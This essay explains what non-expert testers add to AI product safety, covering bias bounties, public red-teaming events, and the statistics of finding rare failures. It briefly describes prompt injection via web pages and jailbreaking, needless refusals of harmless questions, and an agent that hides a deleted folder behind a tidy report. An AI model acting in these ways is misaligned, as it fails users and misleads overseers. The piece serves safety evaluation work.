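# Edge-case feedback from non-expert testers in AI product safety: what it adds and where it falls short

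## What lay testing of AI products is

In lay testing, people with no training in AI, security or the subject at hand try an AI product and tell its developer what went wrong. Companies use it alongside automated tests, checks by their own staff and attacks by hired specialists. Its fairly narrow purpose is to find failures that the developers did not think to look for and to learn how a failure looks to the person it happens to.

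A typical report, from 2021, concerned the model Twitter had been using to crop photographs for its timeline. The model predicted which point in a picture would draw a viewer's eye, and the software cut the preview around that point. Users complained that the cropper treated faces unequally. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) traces the complaint to one PhD student's tweet. Twitter studied the model, published its findings, and then offered prizes to outsiders who could add to them. One entrant looked at memes and reported that the model favoured English lettering over Arabic, so a preview could keep the English and cut out the Arabic. In *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Twitter listed people who communicate in non-Western languages among the groups that its earlier work had not addressed.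 It also wrote that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, but did not say which ones.

An edge case is an input, user or situation that is rare in the developer's own tests and that the product handles badly. It may still be common in the world. Memes in Arabic were an edge case for Twitter, though hundreds of millions of people read Arabic script.

A lay tester is someone outside the developer's organization who tries a product and reports problems, and who has no training in AI, security or the product's subject. Whether someone is a lay tester therefore depends on the product, so a nurse would be a lay tester of a travel planner but an expert tester of a symptom checker.

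The reports go to the product safety team, which some companies call "responsible AI" or "trust and safety". This team decides what the product must not do, tests for it before release and deals with escaped failures. An escaped failure is one that testing missed and users met after release, such as Twitter's trouble with faces. The team starts with triage, sorting the reports by validity, novelty and severity to decide which to act on first. Once engineers have fixed a failure, the team keeps the input that caused it as a regression test, which it reruns on each new version to check whether the failure has come back.

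Lay testing is part of a wider practice that researchers call user-engaged auditing, in which ordinary users look for harmful behaviour with guidance or support from the developer or from researchers. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had tried it. These practitioners wanted to understand how users experience a bad output and to get past their own team's blind spots. They also wanted evidence from real users because it helped them argue for fairness work inside their companies. Deng and colleagues write that teams have blind spots because experts may lack the cultural knowledge or lived experience to know where to look, and because some failures arise only in a setting or a manner of use that nobody on the team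 anticipated.

### Specialists, experts and annotators

People most easily confuse lay testers with security specialists because both do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer can record and fix the failure. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), and computer security adopted the method. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces today's public exercises both to this professional practice and to technology companies' habit of enlisting end users to help with problems such as hacking. Security specialists know techniques that lay testers seldom do, such as how to hide an instruction in a web page that an AI agent will later read and obey. Lay testers can show what happens to somebody who uses the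 product in a way that seemed natural at the time.

NIST, the US standards institute, separates "general public" red teaming from "expert" red teaming in its guidance on generative AI. Public red teaming draws on the life experience of people who would use the product, and can work better with large groups. Expert red teaming draws on specialists in fields such as medicine or biotechnology. A lay tester can report that a chatbot's advice about a medicine was alarming or impossible to follow, but a doctor or pharmacist is needed to spot a wrong dose, particularly when the answer reads well. Where specialists are hard to recruit, NIST suggests combining the two groups, with experts checking or rewriting the public's prompts.

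An annotator reads a conversation and judges whether the product broke a rule. Annotators usually work from written guidelines, on conversations that somebody else had. They may be experts or crowdworkers, so it is the job that distinguishes them from testers. In its report on a pilot evaluation called ARIA, NIST (2025) treats expert annotators' judgements and human testers' perceptions as separate kinds of data. This separation is worth keeping because an annotator who only applies the guidelines will not report a harm that the guidelines leave out.

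### Why a generative model is hard to test

Someone testing an online tax form can list its fields, try extreme values in each, and get the same results when they repeat the tests. None of this works well on a generative model, which generates new text or images in response to whatever the user types.

Users can type anything, in any language, for as many turns as they like. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, call this input space effectively unbounded, so no fixed pool of testers can keep up with it. All testing is therefore sampling. Each sample is made up of probes. A probe is one attempt by a tester to see how the product responds, usually a message or a short conversation. The failure rate is the share of probes or runs of a given kind in which the product fails, so it depends on the probes as well as the product. When Park and colleagues had 71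 people attack a conversational shopping assistant, the average attack success rate was 4.0% when they worked unaided and 14.2% when AI agents helped them, in part by suggesting what to try. A reported failure rate is therefore of very little use without a description of the probes.

The same message can also get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks at random among the more likely ones. An engineer who repeats a tester's message once and sees nothing wrong therefore has not shown that the tester was mistaken.

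According to Park and colleagues, the same output can be safe for one user and harmful for another, and its intended use matters too. A recipe with ground almonds is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a nut allergy who did not think to mention it. For insults and stereotypes, researchers distinguish the in-group (people who belong to the group that a harmful output concerns) from the out-group (people who do not). Someone in the in-group may recognise a slur that an out-group reader misses. A model can also fail by not responding. Google (2022) reported that LaMDA, its conversational model at the time, sometimes produced no response to messages containing certain terms because it had difficulty telling harmless prompts from hostile ones.

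If harm depends on the person, the developer's staff are poorly placed to decide alone what counts as harm. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics*, red teaming of generative AI differs from older security red teaming in that people increasingly accept this point, including technology companies' own employees.

### The five forms of lay feedback

Companies collect lay feedback in five main ways. Programmes vary and some combine two forms, so the table gives the usual arrangement.

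| Form | Who takes part | When | What the team receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report button in the product | Any user who meets a problem and takes the trouble | After release | The flagged answer, perhaps with a category or a comment |
| Limited early release | People who sign up, often let in gradually | After internal tests, before general release | Ratings and comments from fairly natural use |
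| Paid crowd testing | Workers hired through a crowdwork platform | Usually before release | Many short conversations, written to order |
| Public red-teaming event | Volunteers, online or in one room | Before or after release | A large batch of attempts against set targets |
| Bounty or contest | Anyone who meets the entry rules; only winners get a prize | Usually after release | Written submissions that argue for a finding |

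The report button reaches the most people. Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy says that apps that generate content with AI must let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and that developers should use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation. Google (2024) told developers that monitoring and prioritising this feedback is especially important for generative AI. A button can also collect complaints about the safeguards. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked users to report bad outputs and also cases where the content filter had blocked something harmless or let something harmful through. The weakness of report buttons is that a report arrives only after a user has encountered the failure. A team also cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of reports, because it does not know how many people saw the same failure and did not report it.

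A limited early release collects feedback before the full launch. Google released AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out LaMDA, after about a year of internal testing and several rounds of attacks by expert red teamers. People who registered could try three small demos, including a conversation that was supposed to stay on the subject of dogs whatever the user did. They rated each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google did not link these ratings to users' accounts, which protects the testers but makes it harder to learn whom a reply offended. According to NIST, a field test with a large group of users in realistic conditions can also estimate how likely a harm is, which a search for failures cannot do.

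In paid crowd testing, the company decides how many people take part and what they work on. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that crowdsourced testers worked under time limits and reached the model only through an API, which passes messages to the model and returns its answers. Because of the time limits, some testers kept returning to areas where bad outputs came easily, and risks that took more work to expose may have gone untested. Even so, one exercise, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude, produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks.

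*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest descriptions of public red-teaming events. In September and October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with NIST, as part of the ARIA pilot, open to any US resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second, in-person exercise at a security conference, where two teams attacked office software from four companies.

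The 457 enrolments can't be counted as 457 lay testers, because the organisers had specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists and software engineers, among others. Choosing the second team by score probably also favoured people with practice. Judging a programme that is "open to the public" therefore requires knowing who took part, since the phrase describes only the entry rules.

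Bounties and contests have a similar problem. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, could enter Twitter's competition. But Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) gave entrants the model, its code and a week to build their own assessment, which most people cannot do. The contest was a good deal for Twitter. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* reports that the company paid $7,000 in prizes and nothing to roughly 25 other participants, and quotes a member of Twitter's ethics team as saying that the same work would have taken the company a year.

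OpenAI's 2022 contest was much easier to enter, since a ChatGPT user only had to fill in a form. The rules in *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) gave equal weight to novelty, ideas for gathering feedback from a wider set of people, and insight into harms that could occur in ordinary, non-adversarial use. These criteria closely matched lay testing, but the prizes suited it less well. Up to twenty winners would each get $500 in credits for OpenAI's API, which are worth little to someone who does not write software.

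### From 2021 to 2026

Twitter's bounty, which it billed as the industry's first for algorithmic bias, ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021, and the winners were announced at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference. On 25 August 2022, Google began letting small groups of US users into AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). OpenAI ran its feedback contest from 30 November 2022 to the end of that year. Its first public bug bounty, in 2023, covered only security flaws and excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. That summer, DEF CON hosted a far larger event, where students, hackers and researchers tested chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Park and colleagues put the turnout at over 2,000.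 Public bodies adopted the format in 2024, when NIST ran its pilot in the United States and Singapore led a challenge covering nine countries and languages. All five forms remain available to a company in 2026, but the bounties have moved towards professionals. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts some problems its security bounty would not, and addressed it to researchers and ethical hackers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that some other bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted only people with relevant past experience. People without training can more easily take part through the report button, which Google Play now requires, or through sign-up trials such as those at Google Labs, where anyone in an eligible country can try experimental products and send feedback to the teams that built them.

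## What lay testers find and what they miss

Developers miss failures for three main reasons. Sometimes nobody on the team thinks of the situation. Sometimes the team sees the output but does not recognise the harm. And some failures appear only when people use the product in ways the team never tried. Lay testers can help with all three, but each problem requires different testers and a very different number of them.

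### Why developers miss failures

The developers of Twitter's image cropper did not think of pictures with two faces that would not both fit in the preview. The cropper could favour one face over another only in such pictures, so tests on ordinary portraits would have shown nothing wrong. Twitter's users post all sorts of pictures, and one of them noticed the problem. Even when Twitter later studied the model for bias, its team did not think of people who share pictures with Arabic writing on them, and it missed a bias against Arabic lettering that a bounty entrant then found within a week.

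*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) analyses several real cases in which people came across a system's harmful behaviour in daily use. It argues that such users can find problems that centrally organised audits miss, whether or not they understand the algorithm. Deng and colleagues describe cases from this research in which users came together without anyone organising them, guessed at what was going wrong and tested their guesses. A group like this can try things that a single tester might not think of. The cases show that lay people can find problems a developer missed. But because users succeeded in all of them, we can't tell from these cases how often lay people use a faulty product and notice nothing.

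A team can review generated pictures of disabled people and miss the harm in them. Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, had disabled people review such pictures in focus groups. According to the summary in *Inclusive Avatar Guidelines for People with Disabilities* (2025), the pictures perpetuated the misconception that disabled people mostly use wheelchairs and are sad, lonely, incapable and inactive. Any one of these pictures could pass a staff check, since many disabled people do use wheelchairs and no rule forbids a sad face. The harm comes from seeing the same portrayal repeatedly, which disabled people are more likely to notice.

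Once reviewers have named a problem like this, software can measure it. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) followed up on the focus groups' findings by counting what appeared in a much larger set of images. When the prompt was "a person with a disability", nearly 100% of the images contained a wheelchair. For "a chronic illness", the model often drew people in hospital beds with their faces covered. Letting disabled people write the prompts as well can reveal other problems. In an evaluation of this kind, described in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), participants also found that the models defaulted to white people.

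Staff notice some of this themselves. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI products, one practitioner recalled asking a model for an image of a disabled person and getting an angry old man in a wheelchair. Another noticed that disabled people appeared only when the prompt mentioned disability, a pattern nobody could discover from a single image. But these practitioners also reported difficulty involving disabled people in their work, so they mostly offered their own ideas of what the problems might be.

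Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, failed under a pattern of use that the company had not tested. Google launched them in the US in May 2024, and within about two weeks, as Search Engine Roundtable recounts, users were sharing weird, embarrassing and sometimes harmful answers. The best known told people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the episode, describes the testing Google had done, which included red teaming, evaluations on samples of typical queries, and a trial on a share of live searches. It adds that nothing is quite like having millions of people use the feature. That is a fair point, and it also shows the weakness of testing on typical queries, which leave out odd questions by design.

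According to Search Engine Land, Google also said in its defence that some people had been trying to get odd results, so some of the answers in circulation were accidental and others were deliberately provoked. Google added that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure leaves out answers that were wrong, or even dangerous, but did not violate a content policy. It also does not show how many people saw a bad answer, because a million people typing the same words count as one unique query.

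These cases call for different kinds of help. One person who shares memes in Arabic would have been enough to find the cropper's bias against Arabic. Mack and colleagues' reviewers only needed to look at the pictures of disabled people that the models were already producing. But a panel of fifty people would probably have missed most of the searches that embarrassed Google, because each was so rare. A limited early release is more likely to find such failures than a small panel, because it gathers the questions that many people actually ask.

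### What red teamers find and what users report

Companies often recruit lay people as red teamers and ask them to attack the product, which changes what they find. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of conversations from three red-teaming exercises with those of conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the model behaved badly.

One red-teaming set came from Anthropic's 2022 crowdsourced exercise, another from the public contest at DEF CON in August 2023, and the third from STAR itself, in which testers followed detailed instructions. The flagged conversations dated from 2023. The researchers randomly sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each set. A program then turned each conversation into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to conversations with similar content, and sorted all the conversations into twenty clusters. Reviewers read the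 clusters and labeled each one.

The table shows eight of the clusters, with the published counts converted into shares of each set.

| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 1% | under 1% | none |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 11% | 3% | 18% | under 1% |
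| Model unable to respond | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | none |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | under 1% | 21% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | 3% | under 1% | 12% | under 1% |
| Personal and financial data | under 1% | 3% | 13% | under 1% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

Anthropic's crowdworkers concentrated on malicious requests, sexually explicit stories and crime. People at DEF CON tried to get passwords and personal data. Users flagged advice, computer code and refusals. Three clusters (advice, image analysis and software, and cases where the model could not respond) contain almost half of the flagged conversations but only about 1% of the red-teaming ones. None of the red-teaming sets overlapped entirely with the flagged set.

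Refusals were common both at DEF CON and among users, but their significance differed. At DEF CON they typically followed questions about how the model had been trained, and red teamers usually see a refusal only as a failed attempt. When a user asks a harmless question, a refusal is a fault in the product.

A red-team result is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. A company could fix every failure in the Anthropic or DEF CON set and still leave most of its users' complaints unresolved. Replacing specialists with lay people does not solve this, because many of these red teamers were lay people. Lay testers also return to easy targets, and Weidinger and colleagues note that rewards for quick finds can make this worse. A team that wants to know how its product handles a question about a tenancy agreement should ask testers to bring their own questions rather than attack the product.

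Flagged conversations don't show every harm, though. Someone who wanted help with a crime and got it has no reason to flag the answer, and someone who followed bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad. Users also flag answers that are merely useless, so a safety team might reasonably spend more time on one conversation about explosives than on a hundred about broken spreadsheet formulas.

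The comparison has weaknesses. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the clusters may partly reflect differences in style between the models' responses and between red teamers and ordinary users. The conversations also involved different models over about two years. STAR's testers could not upload documents, as many real users can, which may help explain why the software and image cluster contains none of their conversations. The gap would probably narrow if companies gave testers the whole product, not just a text box. These caveats make the exact percentages doubtful, but I would be surprised if they accounted for a gap as wide as half versus 1%.

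### The Bias-a-thon

*Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, a Penn State article on the university's Bias-a-thon contest, reports that everyday users' intuitive strategies were just as effective as experts' technical ones at getting biased answers. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something that its safeguards should block.

The contest ran for three weeks in October and November 2023 and was open to the university's students, staff and faculty. Participants could use any publicly available AI tool, and most chose ChatGPT. Each entry was a screenshot with an explanation of the bias the participant saw in it. Fifty-two people sent in 75 valid entries, and four of them won prizes worth $2,500 in total.

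A screenshot records only one of the answers a model might give. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) therefore retested the entries on nine models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families. The researchers dropped nine entries for low quality and other reasons, which left 66. In 35 of these, the model had to make a choice. One entry, for example, said that a doctor had yelled at a nurse "because he was late" and asked who was late. The researchers rewrote these 35 as two-option puzzles. In the other 31, the model wrote something, such as a story about an engineer, and a language model judged whether the text showed the bias in question. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times, varying the order of the options and the setting that controls how random the answers are.

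Guo and colleagues counted 53 of the 66 entries, or 80%, as reproducible. They sorted these into eight kinds of bias:

- gender, such as assuming that engineers are men
- race, ethnicity and religion, such as casting Black or Muslim people as criminals
- age, such as preferring younger job applicants
- disability, such as assuming that a deaf person cannot catch a bus
- language, such as placing speakers of a dialect in smaller homes
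- history, such as justifying wars that Western countries started
- culture, such as linking Russians with vodka
- politics, in the form of a preference for Democratic candidates

The bar for "reproducible" was low. A puzzle passed if any one of the nine models chose the same option in more than 70% of its runs. A writing prompt passed if any one of the models produced a single biased text. If each model ran each prompt 20 times, a writing prompt had 180 chances to pass, and one mistake by the judging model would have been enough. Puzzles could also pass by chance. If all nine models picked between two options at random 20 times, at least one model would choose the same option more than 70% of the time on nearly a third of the puzzles.

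Five of the nine models had an average score that corresponds to picking the same option in at least 80% of runs, so most were clearly not choosing at random. But consistency doesn't always indicate bias. A model that always says the doctor was late may be assuming that doctors are men, or it may be taking "he" to refer to the subject of the sentence. On the writing prompts, between 17% and 29% of the texts were biased, depending on the model. Many of the 53 entries therefore probably describe real tendencies, but the 80% figure is not a good estimate of how many lay reports hold up. It is also not a success rate for lay testers, because participants sent in the attempts that had worked and nobody counted the others.

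The university's claim that lay intuition was "just as effective" is not based on any measurement. The published paper compares the strategies that nine participants described in interviews with methods from the research literature and notes which overlap. No experts attempted the same task, and nobody measured whether one set of strategies worked more often than the other. An earlier version, *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024), contains no comparison with experts at all.

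It is also doubtful whether all the participants were laypeople. Five of the nine interviewees came from computer science, cybersecurity, informatics or human-computer interaction. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that many participants brought expertise from their own fields and that all of them belonged to a university.

The interviews are still useful because they show where people without specialist methods think to look. Some participants asked about subjects they knew well, raised controversial topics, or picked groups they expected the training data to neglect. One asked ChatGPT for ten love stories and found no same-sex couple in any of them. Another, who had a master's degree in religious studies, recommended asking about a subject on which the tester knows more than one side. These approaches require no technical skill, and a developer can easily turn the love-story request into a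 test.

The article also quotes the contest's organiser as saying that it revealed "a completely fresh set of biases". The paper is more sober, noting with regret that researchers have been reporting biases about professions, crime and hiring for years. The winning entry partly supports the organiser. It showed that models judged a person with clear skin more trustworthy than a person with acne. Biases about appearance are not a new idea, but a team with many tests for gender and race could easily have none for acne. The contest seems to have been better at finding new examples than new kinds of bias, and the examples were worth what it cost.

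### Errors that only a specialist recognises

*Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) shows more clearly what subject knowledge adds. Lutz and Weyl invited 11 Jewish, Muslim and Christian faith leaders to Microsoft Research for a day to test ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-5. The faith leaders were expert testers of how a chatbot answers questions about religion. They tried 738 prompts across 126 scenarios, from questions about scripture to requests for support in a crisis.

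Several of their findings depended on that expertise. An answer about Christianity presented an idea as mainstream, but one participant knew it as a heresy and could name the movement it came from. Another participant noticed that an answer about the Talmud mentioned only one figure and left out others. In a third case, the information appeared accurate but its sources were not credible. Most readers would have had no reason to doubt any of these answers, so a lay tester's approval would have meant little.

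Other findings did not require knowledge of theology. ChatGPT offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team. Neither answer would have seemed unusual on its own, and the difference came out because the two were working together. Lay testers could find many such failures if organisers let them compare answers.

Lutz and Weyl also checked whether standard software would have caught the faith leaders' concerns. They built 671 prompts from the workshop's scenarios, sent them to GPT-4o, an older model, and ran the responses through Microsoft's scorers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 89 responses, or 13%, scored above zero. Many of the others were presumably fine, since the faith leaders had found ChatGPT's answers better than they expected, so the low share alone doesn't show that the scorers missed harm. But a prompt about running up credit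 card debt to prepare for the rapture triggered no flag, and neither did prompts that suggested religious psychosis. Scorers miss harms that their written categories don't cover, as do annotators who only apply their guidelines.

The workshop had no comparison group either. Ordinary believers might have raised many of the same concerns, but Lutz and Weyl had no way to tell which ones. A direct test would give lay people and specialists the same product, task and amount of time. Judges would then decide which failures were real, without knowing who had written each report. Neither the Bias-a-thon nor the workshop did this, so we can't tell from them how much a company loses by using lay testers instead of experts.

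### Failures that a short test cannot reach

Lay testers are poorly suited to testing for dangerous technical capabilities. If a model answers a question about making a chemical weapon, a lay tester can report that it answered, but only a chemist can tell whether the instructions would work, which largely determines how serious the failure is. Lay testers could therefore raise the alarm over a convincing but useless answer and overlook a dull-looking one that solved a real difficulty. Developers also have good reason not to send untrained volunteers looking for such material, and the work belongs with vetted specialists in controlled conditions.

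Slow harms are also difficult to test for, because the test ends before they appear. Lutz and Weyl distinguish a vulnerability, which is something the system does, from a harm, which is what happens to people as a result. The faith leaders saw that ChatGPT tended to affirm users rather than challenge them, and that its follow-up questions never directed anyone to a faith leader or a local community. They feared that people in crisis would come to rely on it and become isolated. But they had only one day, and the organisers encouraged them to stop each conversation after five turns, so they could predict this isolation but not observe it.

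Checking whether the prediction is right requires following the same users for months. Such a study needs lay people as participants rather than as testers. They may not be the best judges of their own case, since someone who gradually grows dependent on a chatbot may see nothing to report. A relative, doctor or member of the clergy might notice earlier. Every faith leader in the workshop already knew of congregants who used language models for religious or personal purposes.

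Lay testers tend to miss failures in the middle of a long autonomous run because they normally see only the request and the result. An AI agent may work for hours without a person watching, opening files, running code and sending messages. If it deletes a folder by mistake, rebuilds most of it and then delivers a tidy report, the tester will probably approve. Finding the mistake means checking the record of the agent's actions, which requires someone who knows what each command does or software that looks for forbidden ones. Lay testers can still say whether their instructions were easy to misread and whether the agent did anything visible that they would not have agreed to.

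### Who is best placed to find which failure

The table lists the group of people most likely to find each type of failure. Many products need several of these groups, and a developer with a small budget should start with the failures that would harm its users most.

| Type of failure | Example | Best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A situation that the team did not think of | A preview that cuts out Arabic text | Lay testers whose languages, habits and circumstances differ from the team's |
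| A harm that the team does not recognise | Pictures that reduce disability to a wheelchair | People whom the output concerns |
| A rare but innocent request | An odd search that produces dangerous advice | Large numbers of users, in an early release or after launch |
| Poor everyday help | Useless advice or a needless refusal | Ordinary users with tasks of their own |
| Unequal treatment of similar people | A prayer for a priest but not for a rabbi | Lay testers from different groups who compare answers, then automated tests |
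| A plausible error in a specialist subject | A heresy presented as mainstream doctrine | Specialists in the subject |
| A technical attack | An instruction hidden in a web page | Security specialists |
| A dangerous technical capability | Working instructions for a chemical weapon | Vetted specialists in controlled conditions |
| A harm that builds over months | Growing isolation or dependence | Researchers who follow users over time, with help from people who know those users |
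| A mistake inside a long autonomous run | A deleted folder behind a tidy report | Engineers who read the record of actions, with monitoring software |

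## How much testing it takes to see a rare failure

Even a panel with the right people can miss a failure if it sends too few probes. The chance of this is easy to calculate, and it is often high for small panels.

### The detection formula and the rule of three

Suppose a product fails on a share p of probes of a certain kind. Each probe then has a chance of 1 − p of going well. If the probes are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances for the next, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is whatever remains:

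1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 0.1% of probes, 1,000 probes give only a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 probes, because the probability of missing the failure every time is then 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 5 probes | In 200 probes | In 5,000 probes | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% | 9 |
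| 1% | 5% | 87% | over 99% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 18% | 99% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 2% | 39% | about 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.0005% | 0.02% | 0.5% | about 3 million |

Many testers will find nothing, even when failures are fairly common. Park and colleagues' unaided testers averaged a 4.0% success rate on the shopping assistant. At that rate, someone who made ten attempts would find no failures about two times in three.

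The formula also assumes that a tester who encounters the failure recognises it. If testers notice only half of the failures they encounter, the team needs about twice as many probes. If nobody on the panel can spot a wrong dose, the panel won't find one however many probes it runs.

The same arithmetic shows which failure rates remain plausible after n probes produce no failure. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate p as implausible if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this "rule of three", a failure rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at 95% confidence, so a product that passes 300 probes could still be failing one time in a hundred.

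Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and advises readers to consider how thoroughly the researchers looked. Both points apply to a product team, whose report of no problems means little unless it includes how many probes the team ran and who checked the answers.

### Why five users are not enough

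Finding rare failures can take far more testers than people who have run usability tests may expect. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) used the same formula to recommend five users. Nielsen and Thomas Landauer had found that a single user revealed 31% of a design's usability problems on average. At that rate, five users find about 84% of the problems, and each further user mostly repeats what the others have shown. But five users who send one probe each together have only a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of probes.

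A badly labelled button is there for every visitor and will confuse many of them, whereas a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to one phrasing in a thousand, and even then only some of the time.

The five-user rule is limited even in usability work. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that five users find 85% of the more obvious problems, those that affect more than a third of users, and just a few of the others. *Why and when five test users aren’t enough* reports that the formula fitted its own data only for simple counts of problems, and that the results could have been highly misleading once the analysis included frequency and severity, and severity is most of what a safety team cares about.

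Nielsen's other advice holds up better. He recommends several small tests, with fixes in between, over one large test, since a fix may not work or may cause a new problem. Five people can show that the product refuses half of all ordinary questions, and it is better to learn this before paying for 3,000 probes. He also limits the rule to comparable users. For a site used by both children and parents, he suggests testing three or four people from each group. That is far too few to find a rare failure that affects only one group.

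### When a varied panel matters

Suppose a voice assistant mishears requests for emergency help in 2% of probes from speakers of one dialect, and in none from anyone else. A team pays for 200 probes. If 10 of them come from speakers of the dialect, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. If 100 of them do, the chance is 87%.

With the total number of probes unchanged, moving more of them to the affected group raises the average failure rate across the panel from 0.1% to 1%, so a different row of the table applies. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the team needs about 150 probes from speakers of the dialect. If it recruited without regard to dialect and 5% of its probes came from these speakers, it would need about 3,000 in total.

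A clean result can hide the same problem. After 200 clean probes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the panel's overall failure rate. For the dialect speakers, who sent only 10 of those probes, a failure rate as high as 26% is plausible. The shortcut 3/n would give 30%, but it is too rough for so few probes. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists can apply the rule within subgroups such as age and gender. A product team should do the same for each group it is worried about.

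The mix of testers makes no difference when a failure affects everyone equally, and it helps much less when the team doesn't know which group a failure will affect. If the affected group could be any one of ten, an even split gives each group 20 of the 200 probes, and the chance of seeing the failure is 33%. Drawing half the panel from one group makes sense only if the team already has a reason to suspect trouble there, and it leaves fewer probes for the other groups. The overall failure rate from such a panel can't be used to estimate the rate among all users unless the team adjusts for each group's real share of users.

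### From thousands of tests to millions of conversations

A failure that occurs in one conversation per million has a 0.5% chance of appearing in 5,000 test conversations. If the released product handles ten million conversations a day, the same failure appears about ten times a day. The team would need about 3 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it before release, which is more than any panel of non-expert testers will supply.

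Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from a small sample, before any failure occurs. For each query, they estimate an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer would show the bad behaviour. Two queries can both get a safe answer in testing even though one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

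Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as more queries are sampled. With a sample of 1,000, the developer can see how risky the worst query in a hundred is, and the worst in a thousand. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query in, say, 100,000 would be. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

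The chance of at least one bad answer at release is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the detection formula with a separate rate for each query. This chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to cause a failure.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but with a forecast of one in 10,000, the true risk could be one in 1,000. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a smaller test on whole answers also gave accurate forecasts.

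The method has two limits for lay testing. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, but going from 5,000 test conversations to a single day of ten million requires a factor of 2,000. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Weidinger and colleagues found that lay red teamers' prompts look very different from ordinary users' messages, so a forecast built on those prompts would apply to a population of red teamers rather than ordinary users. Prompts from a limited early release would suit the method better. Either way, people would supply the queries, but software would have to generate and judge the answers, since 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries makes 100,000.

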